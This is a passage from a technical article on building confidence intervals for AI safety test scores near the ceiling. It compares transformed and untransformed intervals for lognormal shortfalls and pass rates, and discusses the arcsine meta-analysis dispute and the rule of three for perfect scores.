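| Standard | 0.031 to 0.051 | 0.949 to 0.969 |
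| Average-first, log | 0.032 to 0.053 | 0.947 to 0.968 |
| Transform-first, log | 0.017 to 0.024 | 0.976 to 0.983 |

The transform-first interval has less than a one in a billion chance of containing the true mean, although it is only a third as wide as the others. The log of the true mean lies 0.72 above the log of the median, a gap of 8.5 standard errors. With 800 replies, the standard error would halve and the gap would stay the same, so the gap would be 17 standard errors. The average-first interval is also biased on the log scale, but with 200 replies the bias is only about 0.008, or 0.06 standard errors.

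Olsson (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Log-Normal Distribution*, measured the effect in a simulation with a log standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 samples of each size. These are the shares of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true mean:

| Sample size | Transform-first | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 45.2% | 87.9% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 90.4% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
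| 1,000 | 0.0% | 93.8% |

With five observations, the transform-first interval did slightly better than the standard one, so a simulation of very small tests could make it look like an improvement. As the samples grew, its coverage fell to zero, and nearly all the intervals that missed the true mean were below it. According to Olsson, this happens because these are "intervals for some other parameter".

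Olsson also works through a sample of 40 values whose mean is 275 but whose transform-first interval runs from 122 to 232. An average-first interval always contains the sample mean, so a published interval that excludes it is a sign that someone transformed first. In a small sample, a transform-first interval may also contain the sample mean, so finding the mean inside the interval doesn't show which method was used.

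Another problem is that most real shortfalls near the ceiling are exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm. *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles* (2015) handles the same problem in citation counts by adding 1 to every count before taking logs and subtracting 1 after converting back. It notes that this makes the geometric mean only approximate. With shortfalls, the result can depend largely on the constant added. For the graded set, whose mean score is 0.95, adding 1 to every shortfall gives a score of 0.959, but adding 0.001 gives 0.999.

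### Is the geometric mean or the median a better summary?

Some statisticians prefer the transform-first target, mainly because a few extreme values can dominate an arithmetic mean. *Statistics notes* (1996), a short article in the *BMJ*, describes the smaller influence of extreme observations as an advantage of transformed data. In its example of blood fat measurements, the 95% interval for the geometric mean was 0.45 to 0.49 mmol/l, and the interval for the arithmetic mean was wider, at 0.48 to 0.54.

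Motulsky and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for quantities that vary multiplicatively, such as drug potencies. They simulated two groups with true medians of 100 and 400. The interval for the difference in arithmetic means ran from −175 to 739, so that comparison did not distinguish the groups. The ratio of geometric means was 2.9, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.9. If the data are lognormal, the geometric mean also estimates the population median more accurately than the sample median does. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023), about trials that compare two versions of a drug, likewise argues that the median is the more natural comparison for right-skewed blood-level data.

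These are good arguments when the question is about a typical value and the report labels the result as a median or geometric mean. Igelmann and colleagues also prefer the median for describing a typical effect, partly because it is less sensitive to errors in the estimated spread. They make an exception for results used to calculate totals, such as the expected number of events, because those calculations need the mean.

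Safety questions are often about sums. EPA (1992), the US environmental regulator, rejected the geometric mean in its guidance on contaminated sites because a person's long-term intake is the sum of the daily doses. In its example, someone's exposure alternates between 1.0 and 0.01 units a day for eight days, for a total of 4.04 units. Multiplying the arithmetic mean of 0.505 by eight gives that total, but multiplying the geometric mean of 0.1 by eight gives only 0.8.

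The lognormal example has the same problem. Over a million replies, the shortfalls would add up to about 41,000, but projecting from the geometric mean would give 20,000. The worst tenth of replies account for 47% of the total, and the better half for less than 12%. Reducing the influence of extreme replies therefore removes much of what a safety test is supposed to measure.

It can also reverse a ranking. Compare the model in the example, A, with a second model, B, whose median shortfall is slightly higher but whose replies vary less:

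| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median shortfall | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Standard deviation of the logs | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean shortfall | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| Replies with a shortfall above 0.25 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 16,000 |

Model A has the better median and geometric mean, but it produces seriously unsafe replies almost 300 times as often as Model B. An evaluator who transforms first would report 98.0% for A and 97.5% for B.

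The case for the mean assumes that harm is proportional to the shortfall, so that a shortfall of 0.75 represents six times as much harm as one of 0.125. A judge's rubric may not guarantee this. The geometric mean does not avoid the problem, because it depends on ratios between shortfalls. If only the order of the marks is meaningful, the median is still valid, and an evaluator can calculate an interval for it without a transform. But the median can be unaffected by every serious failure. In the graded set, it is 1 despite the reply marked 0.25. The share of replies below a stated cut-off also needs only the order of the marks, and it does count the bad replies.

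Even the mean can be the wrong target if a single reply could cause a disaster. For acute poisoning, the EPA similarly tells assessors to estimate short-term peaks instead of a long-term average. For a safety test, that would mean reporting the rate of the most severe failures separately.

An evaluator who has transformed every score can sometimes recover the mean by correcting the back-transformed estimate. For lognormal data, the correction multiplies that estimate by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logs.

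### Pass/fail scores

Transforming individual pass/fail scores achieves nothing, because a score with only two possible values has only two possible transformed values. Any finite transform then amounts to a straight line:

$$g(s)=g(0)+s\,\big(g(1)-g(0)\big)\qquad\text{for } s=0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The line changes the units of the data but not their shape. Nineteen passes and one failure are still nineteen copies of one number and one of another, with the same amount of skewness. As a special case, a 0/1 error equals its own square, and Samyak and colleagues use this to apply their squared-error formulas to classification.

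Reversing the straight line gives back the standard interval exactly, including its zero width after a perfect score. Applying the curved inverse $g^{-1}$ instead gives a wrong estimate. With the arcsine transform, a failure becomes 0 and a pass becomes $\pi/2$. At a pass rate of 0.95 the average is $0.95\times\pi/2=1.492$, and the inverse, $\sin^2$, turns this into 0.994, so a 5% failure rate appears as 0.6%. The logit and the log of the failure indicator are infinite for a pass. For pass/fail scores, a transform can therefore improve the interval only if the evaluator applies it to the overall pass rate.

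## How do transformed intervals perform for pass/fail scores?

An evaluator can transform the overall pass rate with the logit or the arcsine of the square root. Both transforms have versions that first add a fraction of one to the counts of passes and failures. Near the ceiling, that small addition can change the coverage more than the choice between arcsine and logit.

### The arcsine transform

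After a variance-stabilising transform, the estimate has nearly the same variance at every true pass rate, so its standard error no longer shrinks as the estimated pass rate approaches 1.

The delta method shows which function has this property. The variance of $\hat p$ is $p(1-p)/n$, so the variance of $g(\hat p)$ is approximately

$$g'(p)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

For this to be the same at every $p$, the slope $g'(p)$ has to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Taking half of that expression as the slope and substituting $p=\sin^2\theta$ gives

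$$g(p)=\int\frac{dp}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\int\frac{2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{2\sin\theta\cos\theta}\,d\theta=\theta=\arcsin\sqrt p .$$

The transformed estimate is an angle with a variance of about $1/(4n)$, which no longer depends on $p$. With $z=1.96$, the plain arcsine interval is

$$\sin^2\!\Big(\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{2\sqrt n}\Big).$$

An evaluator has to cut the angles off at 0 and $\pi/2$, because the sine starts to fall again beyond $\pi/2$.

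The variance of $1/(4n)$ is an approximation. Warton and Hui (2011), writing for ecologists in *The arcsine is asinine*, warn that it typically works badly for proportions near 0 and 1. An exact calculation for 100 prompts shows that the true variance is 35% larger than $1/(4n)$ at a pass rate of 0.97 and 61% larger at 0.99.

The statistician Francis Anscombe published a correction in 1948. Near the ceiling, the number of failures $X$ has approximately a Poisson distribution with some mean $m$, and the angle's distance from $\pi/2$ is approximately $\sqrt{X/n}$. Adding a constant $c$ to the failures changes the variance of the square root to

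$$\operatorname{Var}\sqrt{X+c}\;\approx\;\frac14\Big(1+\frac{3-8c}{8m}\Big),$$

and the leading error disappears if $c=3/8$. Anscombe's interval therefore replaces $\hat p$ in the arcsine formula with

$$\check p=\frac{k+3/8}{n+3/4},$$

where $k$ is the number of passes. With 100 prompts, the variance is then 2% below $1/(4n)$ at a pass rate of 0.97 and 28% below it at 0.99. An older version, which goes back to Maurice Bartlett in 1936, adds 1/2 instead of 3/8.

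The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine, from 1950, averages two angles:

$$\theta=\frac12\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{n+1}}+\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{n+1}}\right).$$

Its variance is about $1/(4n+2)$. Converting an angle back is harder here because the inverse contains the sample size. J. J. Miller derived it in 1978:

$$p=\frac12\left[1-\operatorname{sgn}(\cos2\theta)\sqrt{1-\Big(\sin2\theta+\frac{\sin2\theta-1/\sin2\theta}{n}\Big)^2}\,\right].$$

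The formula is valid only between the angle for no passes and the angle for $n$ passes. Jeong (2018) shows in *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation* that the formula still returns numbers outside that range, but they are wrong. Jeong fixes this by setting the result to 0 below the range and to 1 above it.

### The logit and Wilson intervals

The logit interval is built on the log of the odds:

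$$\ln\frac{k}{n-k}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}} .$$

It does not exist when a model passes every prompt, so an evaluator needs a separate rule for that case. Adding half a pass and half a failure removes the gap. The centre becomes $\ln\frac{k+1/2}{n-k+1/2}$, and Brown and colleagues pair it with the variance estimate

$$\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{n(k+1)(n-k+1)} .$$

The Wilson interval uses no transform. It contains every candidate pass rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself:

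$$(\hat p-p)^2\le \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Solving the quadratic gives the ends:

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}} .$$

The Wilson and logit intervals look unrelated, but Newcombe (2001), in *Logit Confidence Intervals and the Inverse Sinh Transformation*, reports that both are symmetric on the logit scale. The reason lies in the same quadratic. Its two roots, the lower end $L$ and the upper end $U$, multiply to $\hat p^2/(1+z^2/n)$. Writing the quadratic for failures instead of passes gives $(1-L)(1-U)=(1-\hat p)^2/(1+z^2/n)$. Dividing one by the other leaves

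$$\frac{L}{1-L}\cdot\frac{U}{1-U}=\left(\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right)^2 ,$$

and taking logs shows that the logits of $L$ and $U$ average to the logit of $\hat p$. For nineteen passes in twenty, the Wilson interval runs from 0.764 to 0.991, or from odds of 3.23 to odds of 111.6. Their product is 361, the square of the observed odds of 19.

The widths are also related. If the logit interval extends $w$ on each side of the estimate, the Wilson interval extends

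$$2\sinh^{-1}(w/2),$$

where $\sinh^{-1}$ is the inverse hyperbolic sine. This is always smaller than $w$, so the Wilson interval lies inside the logit interval whenever there is at least one pass and one failure. For nineteen in twenty, $w$ is 2.01 and the Wilson interval extends 1.77.

### The exact and Jeffreys intervals

The exact interval discards a candidate pass rate if it gives a probability of 2.5% or less to a result at least as high as the observed one, or to a result at least as low. Its ends are quantiles of two beta distributions:

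$$L=B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1),\qquad U=B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k),$$

where $B(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a Beta($a$, $b$) variable falls with probability $q$. After a perfect score the upper end is 1.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does, and the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta($k+1/2$, $n-k+1/2$) distribution. Brown and colleagues set the upper end to 1 after a perfect score and the lower end to 0 when there are no passes. They show that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the exact one. In a comment printed with their paper, Malay Ghosh points out that the Jeffreys prior is uniform on the arcsine scale, so this interval is related to the arcsine intervals.

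For nineteen passes in twenty, the methods give these results:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.854 to 1.046 |
| Plain arcsine | 0.815 to 1.000 |
| Freeman-Tukey | 0.798 to 1.000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.789 to 0.995 |
| Anscombe arcsine | 0.787 to 0.998 |
| Wilson | 0.764 to 0.991 |
| Exact | 0.751 to 0.999 |
| Logit, half added | 0.746 to 0.983 |
| Logit | 0.718 to 0.993 |

### Coverage with 100 prompts

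The table below repeats the exact calculation used earlier for the standard interval, which contains the true pass rate 63% of the time when that rate is 0.99 and 80% of the time when it is 0.97. For each method, the table lists the failure counts that give an interval containing the true rate. The logit interval is undefined for a perfect score, so the calculation uses the exact limits in that case.

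| Method | Failures covered at 0.99 | Coverage at 0.99 | Failures covered at 0.97 | Coverage at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arcsine | 1 to 3 | 61.6% | 1 to 7 | 94.2% |
| Anscombe arcsine | 0 to 3 | 98.2% | 1 to 6 | 92.1% |
| Freeman-Tukey | 0 to 4 | 99.7% | 1 to 7 | 94.2% |
| Logit | 0 to 3 | 98.2% | 0 to 6 | 96.9% |
| Logit, half added | 0 to 2 | 92.1% | 0 to 5 | 91.9% |
| Wilson | 0 to 2 | 92.1% | 0 to 6 | 96.9% |
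| Exact | 0 to 3 | 98.2% | 0 to 7 | 98.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 3 | 98.2% | 1 to 6 | 92.1% |

When the true pass rate is 0.99, the plain arcsine interval does slightly worse than the standard interval. After a perfect score, which occurs in 36.6% of samples, its lower end is 0.9904, just above the true rate. Anscombe's version, which adds 3/8, lowers that end to 0.975 and raises coverage from 61.6% to 98.2%. Brown and colleagues also found the plain version "much worse" than Anscombe's.

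Adding a constant does not always help. Adding half a failure to the logit pulls the estimate towards one half. With three failures in 100, the upper end of the interval is then 0.987, which excludes a pass rate of 0.99. The plain logit with exact limits for perfect scores does better at both pass rates.

Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025), in *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, changed the counts only when none or all of a sample's observations were events. In their simulations of single proportions between 0.99 and 0.9999, the unadjusted logit had grossly inadequate coverage when the proportion was close to 1. Moving the count by half an event in those samples fixed this, and the best adjustment for Freeman-Tukey was 0.15. Their samples had 2,500 to 12,500 observations, so these adjustments may not be best for 100 prompts.

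The ranking of the methods depends on the true pass rate. Coverage for Anscombe's version is much closer to 95% than coverage for the plain arcsine interval at 0.99, but further from it at 0.97. The Wilson interval covers less often than the Jeffreys interval at 0.99 and more often at 0.97. Even a very small change in the true rate can matter. When it rises from 0.99 to 0.9905, the plain arcsine interval's coverage jumps from 61.6% to 98.4%, because the interval after a perfect score now contains the true rate.

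The methods that do well in the table have low coverage at some true rates outside it. With 100 prompts, the Wilson interval after one failure ends at 0.99823. If the true rate is 0.99824, only a sample with no failures gives an interval that contains it, so coverage is 83.8%. Brown and colleagues show that coverage still dips to 83.8% however large the test is, at a failure rate of about $0.1765/n$ when $n$ is large. Coverage of the half-added logit interval falls further, to 69.7% at a true rate of 0.9964, where the Wilson interval's coverage is 94.9%.

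Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the upper Wilson limit with a Poisson limit when there are one, two or three failures (one or two if $n$ is below 50). With three failures in 100, this raises the upper limit from 0.9897 to 0.9918. The interval then includes 0.99, so coverage at a true pass rate of 0.99 rises from 92.1% to 98.2%.

They also report that the coverage of Anscombe's interval falls to zero very close to 0 and 1. Their formula does not cap the angle at $\pi/2$, so after a perfect score on 100 prompts the upper end of the interval drops back to 0.9986, which excludes every higher pass rate. Capping the angle removes the problem.

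### Widths and recommendations

An interval can reach high coverage simply by being wide, so Brown and colleagues also compared expected lengths, meaning the average width over all possible samples. The logit interval covered well away from 0 and 1 but was "unnecessarily long", with a larger expected length than even the exact interval. One failure in 100 illustrates this:

- The logit interval runs from 0.932 to 0.999 and is 6.6 percentage points wide.
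- The exact interval runs from 0.946 to 1.000 and is 5.4 points wide.
- The Wilson interval runs from 0.946 to 0.998 and is 5.3 points wide.

Adding 0.5 to each count made the logit interval shorter overall, but Brown and colleagues judged the adjusted interval's coverage unsatisfactory. In another comment on the paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull viewed the plain logit interval more favorably. They noted that with exact limits for the extreme samples, its coverage resembles the Wilson interval's, although it is considerably more conservative in small samples.

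For up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti-Coull interval because it is the simplest to explain. It adds $z^2/2$ (about 1.92) passes and the same number of failures, then applies the standard formula. With 100 prompts, it covers the true pass rate 98.2% of the time when that rate is 0.99 and 96.9% when it is 0.97. It is never shorter than the Wilson interval, and for samples of up to about 20 it is on average 0.02 to 0.04 longer than the Jeffreys interval. Agresti and Coull prefer the Wilson interval for practical work and their own for teaching.

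These recommendations come from comparisons over the whole range of pass rates. For a safety test, a more relevant figure is the Wilson interval's lowest coverage when at least one failure is expected. In large samples this is about 92%, which matches the table's coverage at a pass rate of 0.99, where exactly one failure is expected. When at least five failures are expected, the lowest coverage is 93.6%.

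Brown and colleagues reject the exact interval as "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must be at least 95% at every true rate. Several commentators wanted that guarantee. George Casella argued that an interval labelled 95% should cover at least that often. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta pointed to refined exact intervals that keep the guarantee but are narrower than the Clopper-Pearson version, and they called the remaining extra width negligible. Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals can be 8% to 10% wider on average than the Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, and that most modern methods only claim approximate coverage. For a developer who publishes a safety claim, overstating confidence is probably worse than reporting an interval 10% wider.

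### Which side the misses fall on

Two methods with the same coverage can miss the true rate in different directions. When the true rate is 0.97, the Jeffreys and half-added logit intervals both contain it in about 92% of tests. The Jeffreys interval lies entirely above the true rate in 4.8% of tests, those with a perfect score, and entirely below it in 3.1%. The half-added logit interval is never entirely above the true rate, but is entirely below it in 8.1% of tests.

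The Wilson interval leans the same way as the logit. At 0.99 it is too low in 7.9% of tests and never too high, and at 0.97 it is too low in 3.1% and again never too high. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found this pattern across the whole range of pass rates. They calculated the coverage of one-sided 95% limits with 30 items:

- Wilson and logit lower limits covered too often when the true rate was high and too rarely when it was low. By symmetry, their upper limits cover too rarely when the true rate is high.
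- The exact lower limit covered 100% of the time at true rates of 0.905 and above.
- The Jeffreys limit had large dips in coverage near both 0 and 1.
- The plain arcsine limit was biased, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other.

An evaluator who needs a cautious lower limit on a high pass rate can therefore rely on the Wilson interval more than its two-sided coverage suggests. The upper limit is less reliable, and an evaluator who used it to argue that a model's pass rate must be below 99% would be wrong too often.

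Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, compared 55 methods by their errors on each side. Coverage at one fixed rate jumps about, so they let the true rate vary randomly around a central value and averaged the errors. By this measure, three methods were practically equivalent and had well-balanced errors:

- Bartlett's arcsine interval, which adds 1/2 to each count. Its errors were closer to 2.5% than those of the Anscombe and Freeman-Tukey versions.
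- The Jeffreys interval with modified limits for the most extreme counts.
- The mid-P interval, a variant of the exact interval that counts only half the probability of the observed result.

They recommend the mid-P interval for almost all uses, partly because it extends to logistic regression. They prefer the exact interval for comparisons with a fixed threshold under controlled conditions, such as in a clinical trial, because nothing smooths out the jumps in coverage there. A safety test with a fixed number of items and a pass mark chosen in advance is close to that exception.

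Their examples of lopsided errors included the logit with half added. With 2,048 items and about eight expected failures, it overstated the failure rate in 4.5% of cases and understated it in 0.3%. The total of 4.8% is close to the nominal 5%, so checking only two-sided coverage would not have revealed the imbalance.

Their practical example is a medical study in which one of 225 patients had an adverse outcome. The study gave an interval of 0% to 1.3% for the risk but did not report which method it used. For the same data, the upper end ranges from 0.9% to 3.1% depending on the method.

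Brown and colleagues explain the difference between the methods with theory. Averaged over the jumps, the Jeffreys interval's error on each side shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and they believe the same holds for mid-P. The Wilson interval's errors on the two sides do not shrink that fast, but they have opposite signs and largely cancel in the total. They think whether this is good enough depends on whether anyone will read the ends of the interval separately, and people usually do for safety scores.

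### The dispute over arcsine transforms

Warton and Hui argue that analysts should stop using the arcsine transform altogether. Of 51 papers in the journal *Ecology* that analysed proportions, 20 used it and 13 used logistic regression, which models the log odds directly and takes the variance from the binomial distribution. Besides the poor approximation near 0 and 1, Warton and Hui make three objections:

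- The transform equalises the variances of several proportions only if they all come from the same number of trials.
- A coefficient on the arcsine scale has no simple meaning, whereas in logistic regression it gives a factor by which the odds change.
- Predictions can turn back on themselves because the sine is periodic. In one example, a model fitted on the arcsine scale predicted the same 0.42% loss of leaf area for leaves that took 5.35 days to expand and for leaves that took 19 days, although the fitted loss was supposed to increase with time.

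They also found that the choice between the arcsine transform and logistic regression can change a conclusion. In a reanalysis of data on fish that feed at night, the effect of a species' position in the food chain had a p-value of 0.061 with the arcsine transform and 0.022 with logistic regression that allowed for extra variation between species.

The reply, *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, came from the makers of ANOPA, a software package that analyses proportions on the arcsine scale. It objects that logistic regression produces false positives in very small groups. Its example compares three successes in three with one success in three. If success and failure are equally likely, 14 of the 64 possible outcomes have a difference at least that large, so the result is unremarkable. The arcsine analysis gives a p-value of 0.14, while a likelihood-ratio test from logistic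 regression gives 0.051, so the objection has some merit. The paper's explanation, that the logit does not stabilise the variance, is less convincing because logistic regression does not assume a constant variance. The problem here is that the test applies a large-sample approximation to six observations.

Most of this argument is about comparing groups or fitting trends. A single pass rate has one sample size and no trend to extrapolate, so the only remaining objection is that the approximation is poor near the ceiling. The added constant largely fixes this.

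Researchers also disagree about how to pool proportions from several studies. *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to transform each study's proportion, average the results, and convert the average back. With the Freeman-Tukey transform, converting back requires a single sample size, but the pooled studies may have different ones. Miller proposed using the harmonic mean of their sample sizes.

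In *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis*, Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019) pooled five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, with sample sizes from 29 to more than 200,000. The plain arcsine transform gave 1.94 infections per 1,000 people, and logistic regression gave 1.95. The Freeman-Tukey transform gave 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, even though all five studies had found infections.

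The harmonic mean of the sample sizes was only 85 because the small studies dominate it. With 85 people, the smallest possible Freeman-Tukey angle is 0.054, which corresponds to no infections. The pooled angle was 0.044, below this minimum, so the software returned zero. Near the ceiling, the pooled angle could instead exceed the largest possible value, and the pooled pass rate would then come out as exactly 100% even if every test had failures.

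Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, attribute the problem to the forward transform. Because its formula contains $n$, it puts proportions from samples of different sizes on different scales. This reverses the order of two of the hepatitis studies. The rate of 32 cases in 16,557 people is higher than 1 in 676, but its transformed value is lower (0.0443 against 0.0464).

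The problem is easy to reproduce with safety scores. Suppose a model passes 99 of 100 prompts on one test and 9,900 of 10,000 on another. The failure rate is 1% on both, but its Freeman-Tukey angle is 0.120 on the small test and 0.100 on the large one. Pooling the two angles by precision and converting back with the harmonic mean of the test sizes, 198, gives an interval for the pass rate of 99.02% to 99.41%, which excludes the 99% observed on both tests.

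Defenders of the transform blame the harmonic mean. Doi and colleagues had proposed in 2013 to replace it with the inverse of the pooled variance, which acts as an effective sample size, and Doi and Xu replied in 2021 that the criticisms were themselves seriously misleading. In the two-test example, this sample size is 10,101, and the interval becomes a sensible 98.79% to 99.18%. Abdulmajeed and colleagues applied the same method to the hepatitis data and got 1.91 infections per 1,000, with an interval from 1.18 to 2.80.

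Röver and Friede were not persuaded, because a better inverse may only hide the fact that the proportions were never on a common scale. For the two studies with reversed order, the inverse-variance method gives a pooled rate slightly above both observed rates. Röver and Friede do accept the Freeman-Tukey transform for a single proportion, where they consider it better than the plain arcsine. In the coverage table above, it is better at a pass rate of 0.99, and the two transforms tie at 0.97.

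Abdulmajeed and colleagues (2025) simulated pooled analyses of ten studies each. Freeman-Tukey intervals covered the true value 94.5% of the time for extremely small proportions and 95% for extremely large ones. Logit intervals covered it 86% and 87.5% of the time, respectively. For mid-range proportions, both methods covered it 95% of the time. Sample size had a tiny effect on the transformed value, about 0.007, compared with the effect of the proportion.

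This is good evidence against pooling unadjusted logits near the ceiling, but it does not settle the dispute. The simulations compared Freeman-Tukey only with the logit, while critics of Freeman-Tukey recommend the plain arcsine or logistic regression. The stated sample sizes also differed by a factor of at most five, compared with a factor of about 7,000 in the hepatitis data.

Researchers still use the Freeman-Tukey transform for language models. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which pools accuracies in sentiment analysis, uses it because accuracies near 1.0 made the variance unstable on the logit scale. The documentation for metafor, a widely used statistics package, describes the transform as good at stabilising the variance of proportions but now warns about using the harmonic mean to convert pooled results back. It suggests the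 plain arcsine or logistic regression as alternatives. In the two-test example, the plain arcsine gives an interval of 98.80% to 99.18%, almost the same as the repaired Freeman-Tukey method, and the evaluator does not have to choose a sample size for the conversion.

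## What interval fits a perfect score?

A model that passes all $n$ prompts has an estimated failure rate of zero, which is also the natural lower limit of an interval for its true failure rate $q$. The interval then depends only on its upper limit, which is how high $q$ could be even though no failure appeared. With 100 prompts, common methods put this limit anywhere from 1.0% to 7.4%.

### Why the plain transforms break down

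The plain logit gives no limit for a perfect score, because the odds of passing are $n$ to 0 and have no finite logarithm. Adding a constant $c$ to both counts gives a limit, but it depends heavily on $c$. With 100 prompts and the usual variance formula, $1/(k+c)+1/(n-k+c)$, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6.6% for $c=1$, 7.4% for $c=1/2$ and 33% for $c=1/10$. The smallest constant gives the largest limit because the standard error is about $1/\sqrt c$, which grows as $c$ shrinks.

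The half-added logit interval of Brown and colleagues uses a different variance formula, which gives an upper limit of 3.5% instead of 7.4%. Its lower limit is 0.07%, so after a perfect score the interval excludes a failure rate of 0.05%, even though a model with that rate would pass all 100 prompts 95% of the time. An evaluator should therefore set the lower limit to zero.

The plain arcsine interval does exist after a perfect score, but it is too short. Its upper limit for the failure rate is

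$$\sin^2\!\Big(\frac{z}{2\sqrt n}\Big)\approx\frac{z^2}{4n}=\frac{0.96}{n}.$$

A model with a failure rate of $0.96/n$ has a probability of about $e^{-0.96}$, or 38%, of passing every prompt. The interval therefore excludes failure rates that would produce a perfect score more than a third of the time.

### The rule of three

The exact limit comes directly from the probability of a perfect score, which is $(1-q)^n$ for independent prompts. The one-sided 95% limit is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

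$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}.$$

Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives the rule of three, which sets the upper 95% limit at about $3/n$ when $n$ trials produce no failures. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on this side, so its upper limit is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$.

A 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule well known. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits that article with stressing that zero observed events does not mean zero risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided that $n$ is above 30. According to Richard Browne's letter in Browne and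 Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, $3/n$ is too high in smaller samples, exceeding the exact limit by 7.8% at $n=20$. Browne mistakenly wrote the exact formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, which with 100 prompts would give a limit of 0.05% instead of 2.95%.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how to report a perfect score. Its system uses language models to translate plain text into an engineering modelling language, and it succeeded in all 604 cases. The paper gives a one-sided exact lower limit of 99.51% for the success rate and restricts the claim to cases drawn from the mixture it tested.

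The count $n$ should include only items that could have failed. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, tested a checker on 271 deliberately altered items, of which 209 were defective. Only a defective item can be wrongly accepted, so $n$ is 209 and the Wilson limit on the rate of wrong acceptances is 1.8%. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 items and reported 1.4%. A safety evaluator would make the same mistake by counting harmless prompts in a test of harmful replies.

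The rule also limits the failure rate, not the number of failures in the next test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to using 3 as the upper limit for a second test of the same size. With a uniform prior and a large $n$, that test has at most three failures with probability $1-(1/2)^4$, or 93.75%. Allowing four failures raises the probability to 96.9%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four".

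### The same data, different limits

The last column of the table below gives the probability that a model whose true failure rate equals the upper limit would pass all 100 prompts. The limits come from two-sided 95% intervals except where marked. Kerman (2011) proposed the neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*.

| Method | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a perfect score at that rate |
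|---|---|---|
| Plain arcsine | 0.96% | 38% |
| Neutral prior | 1.99% | 13% |
| Jeffreys | 2.47% | 8.2% |
| Anscombe arcsine | 2.51% | 7.9% |
| Exact, one-sided | 2.95% | 5.0% |
| Logit, half added (Brown and colleagues' variance) | 3.48% | 2.9% |
| Uniform prior | 3.59% | 2.6% |
| Exact, two-sided | 3.62% | 2.5% |
| Wilson | 3.70% | 2.3% |
| Agresti-Coull | 4.44% | 1.1% |
| Logit, half added (usual variance) | 7.42% | 0.05% |

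The highest limit is almost eight times the lowest, although every row uses the same 100 passes. The data contribute only the function $(1-q)^n$, which is highest at $q=0$ and falls as $q$ increases. They contain no failures from which to estimate a spread, so the spread has to come from the added constant or the prior.

For Bayesian intervals the mathematics is simple. Near zero, a Beta($a$, $a$) prior is proportional to $q^{a-1}$, and $(1-q)^n$ is close to $e^{-nq}$. Writing $m=nq$ for the expected number of failures in the test, the posterior distribution is approximately proportional to

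$$m^{a-1}e^{-m}.$$

This expression does not contain $n$. The upper limit is about $3.7/n$ for a uniform prior ($a=1$), $2.5/n$ for Jeffreys and $2.0/n$ for the neutral prior, and it falls to zero as $a$ does. A larger test shrinks all of these limits but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The uniform limit is almost 50% higher than the Jeffreys limit when there are no failures, compared with only about 4% higher when there are ten failures in a large test.

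Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too small after a perfect score, so their modified version replaces it with the two-sided exact limit. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two methods for language models, Wilson and the uniform prior, which differ by only 0.1 percentage points here.

### Should a safety claim use a one-sided limit?

The main argument for a one-sided limit is that a two-sided interval reserves half of its 5% error for a lower limit on the failure rate, and that limit is always zero after a perfect score. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even when failures are possible, the exact interval often gives a lower limit of zero for rare harmful outputs, because a higher limit requires an extremely large sample.

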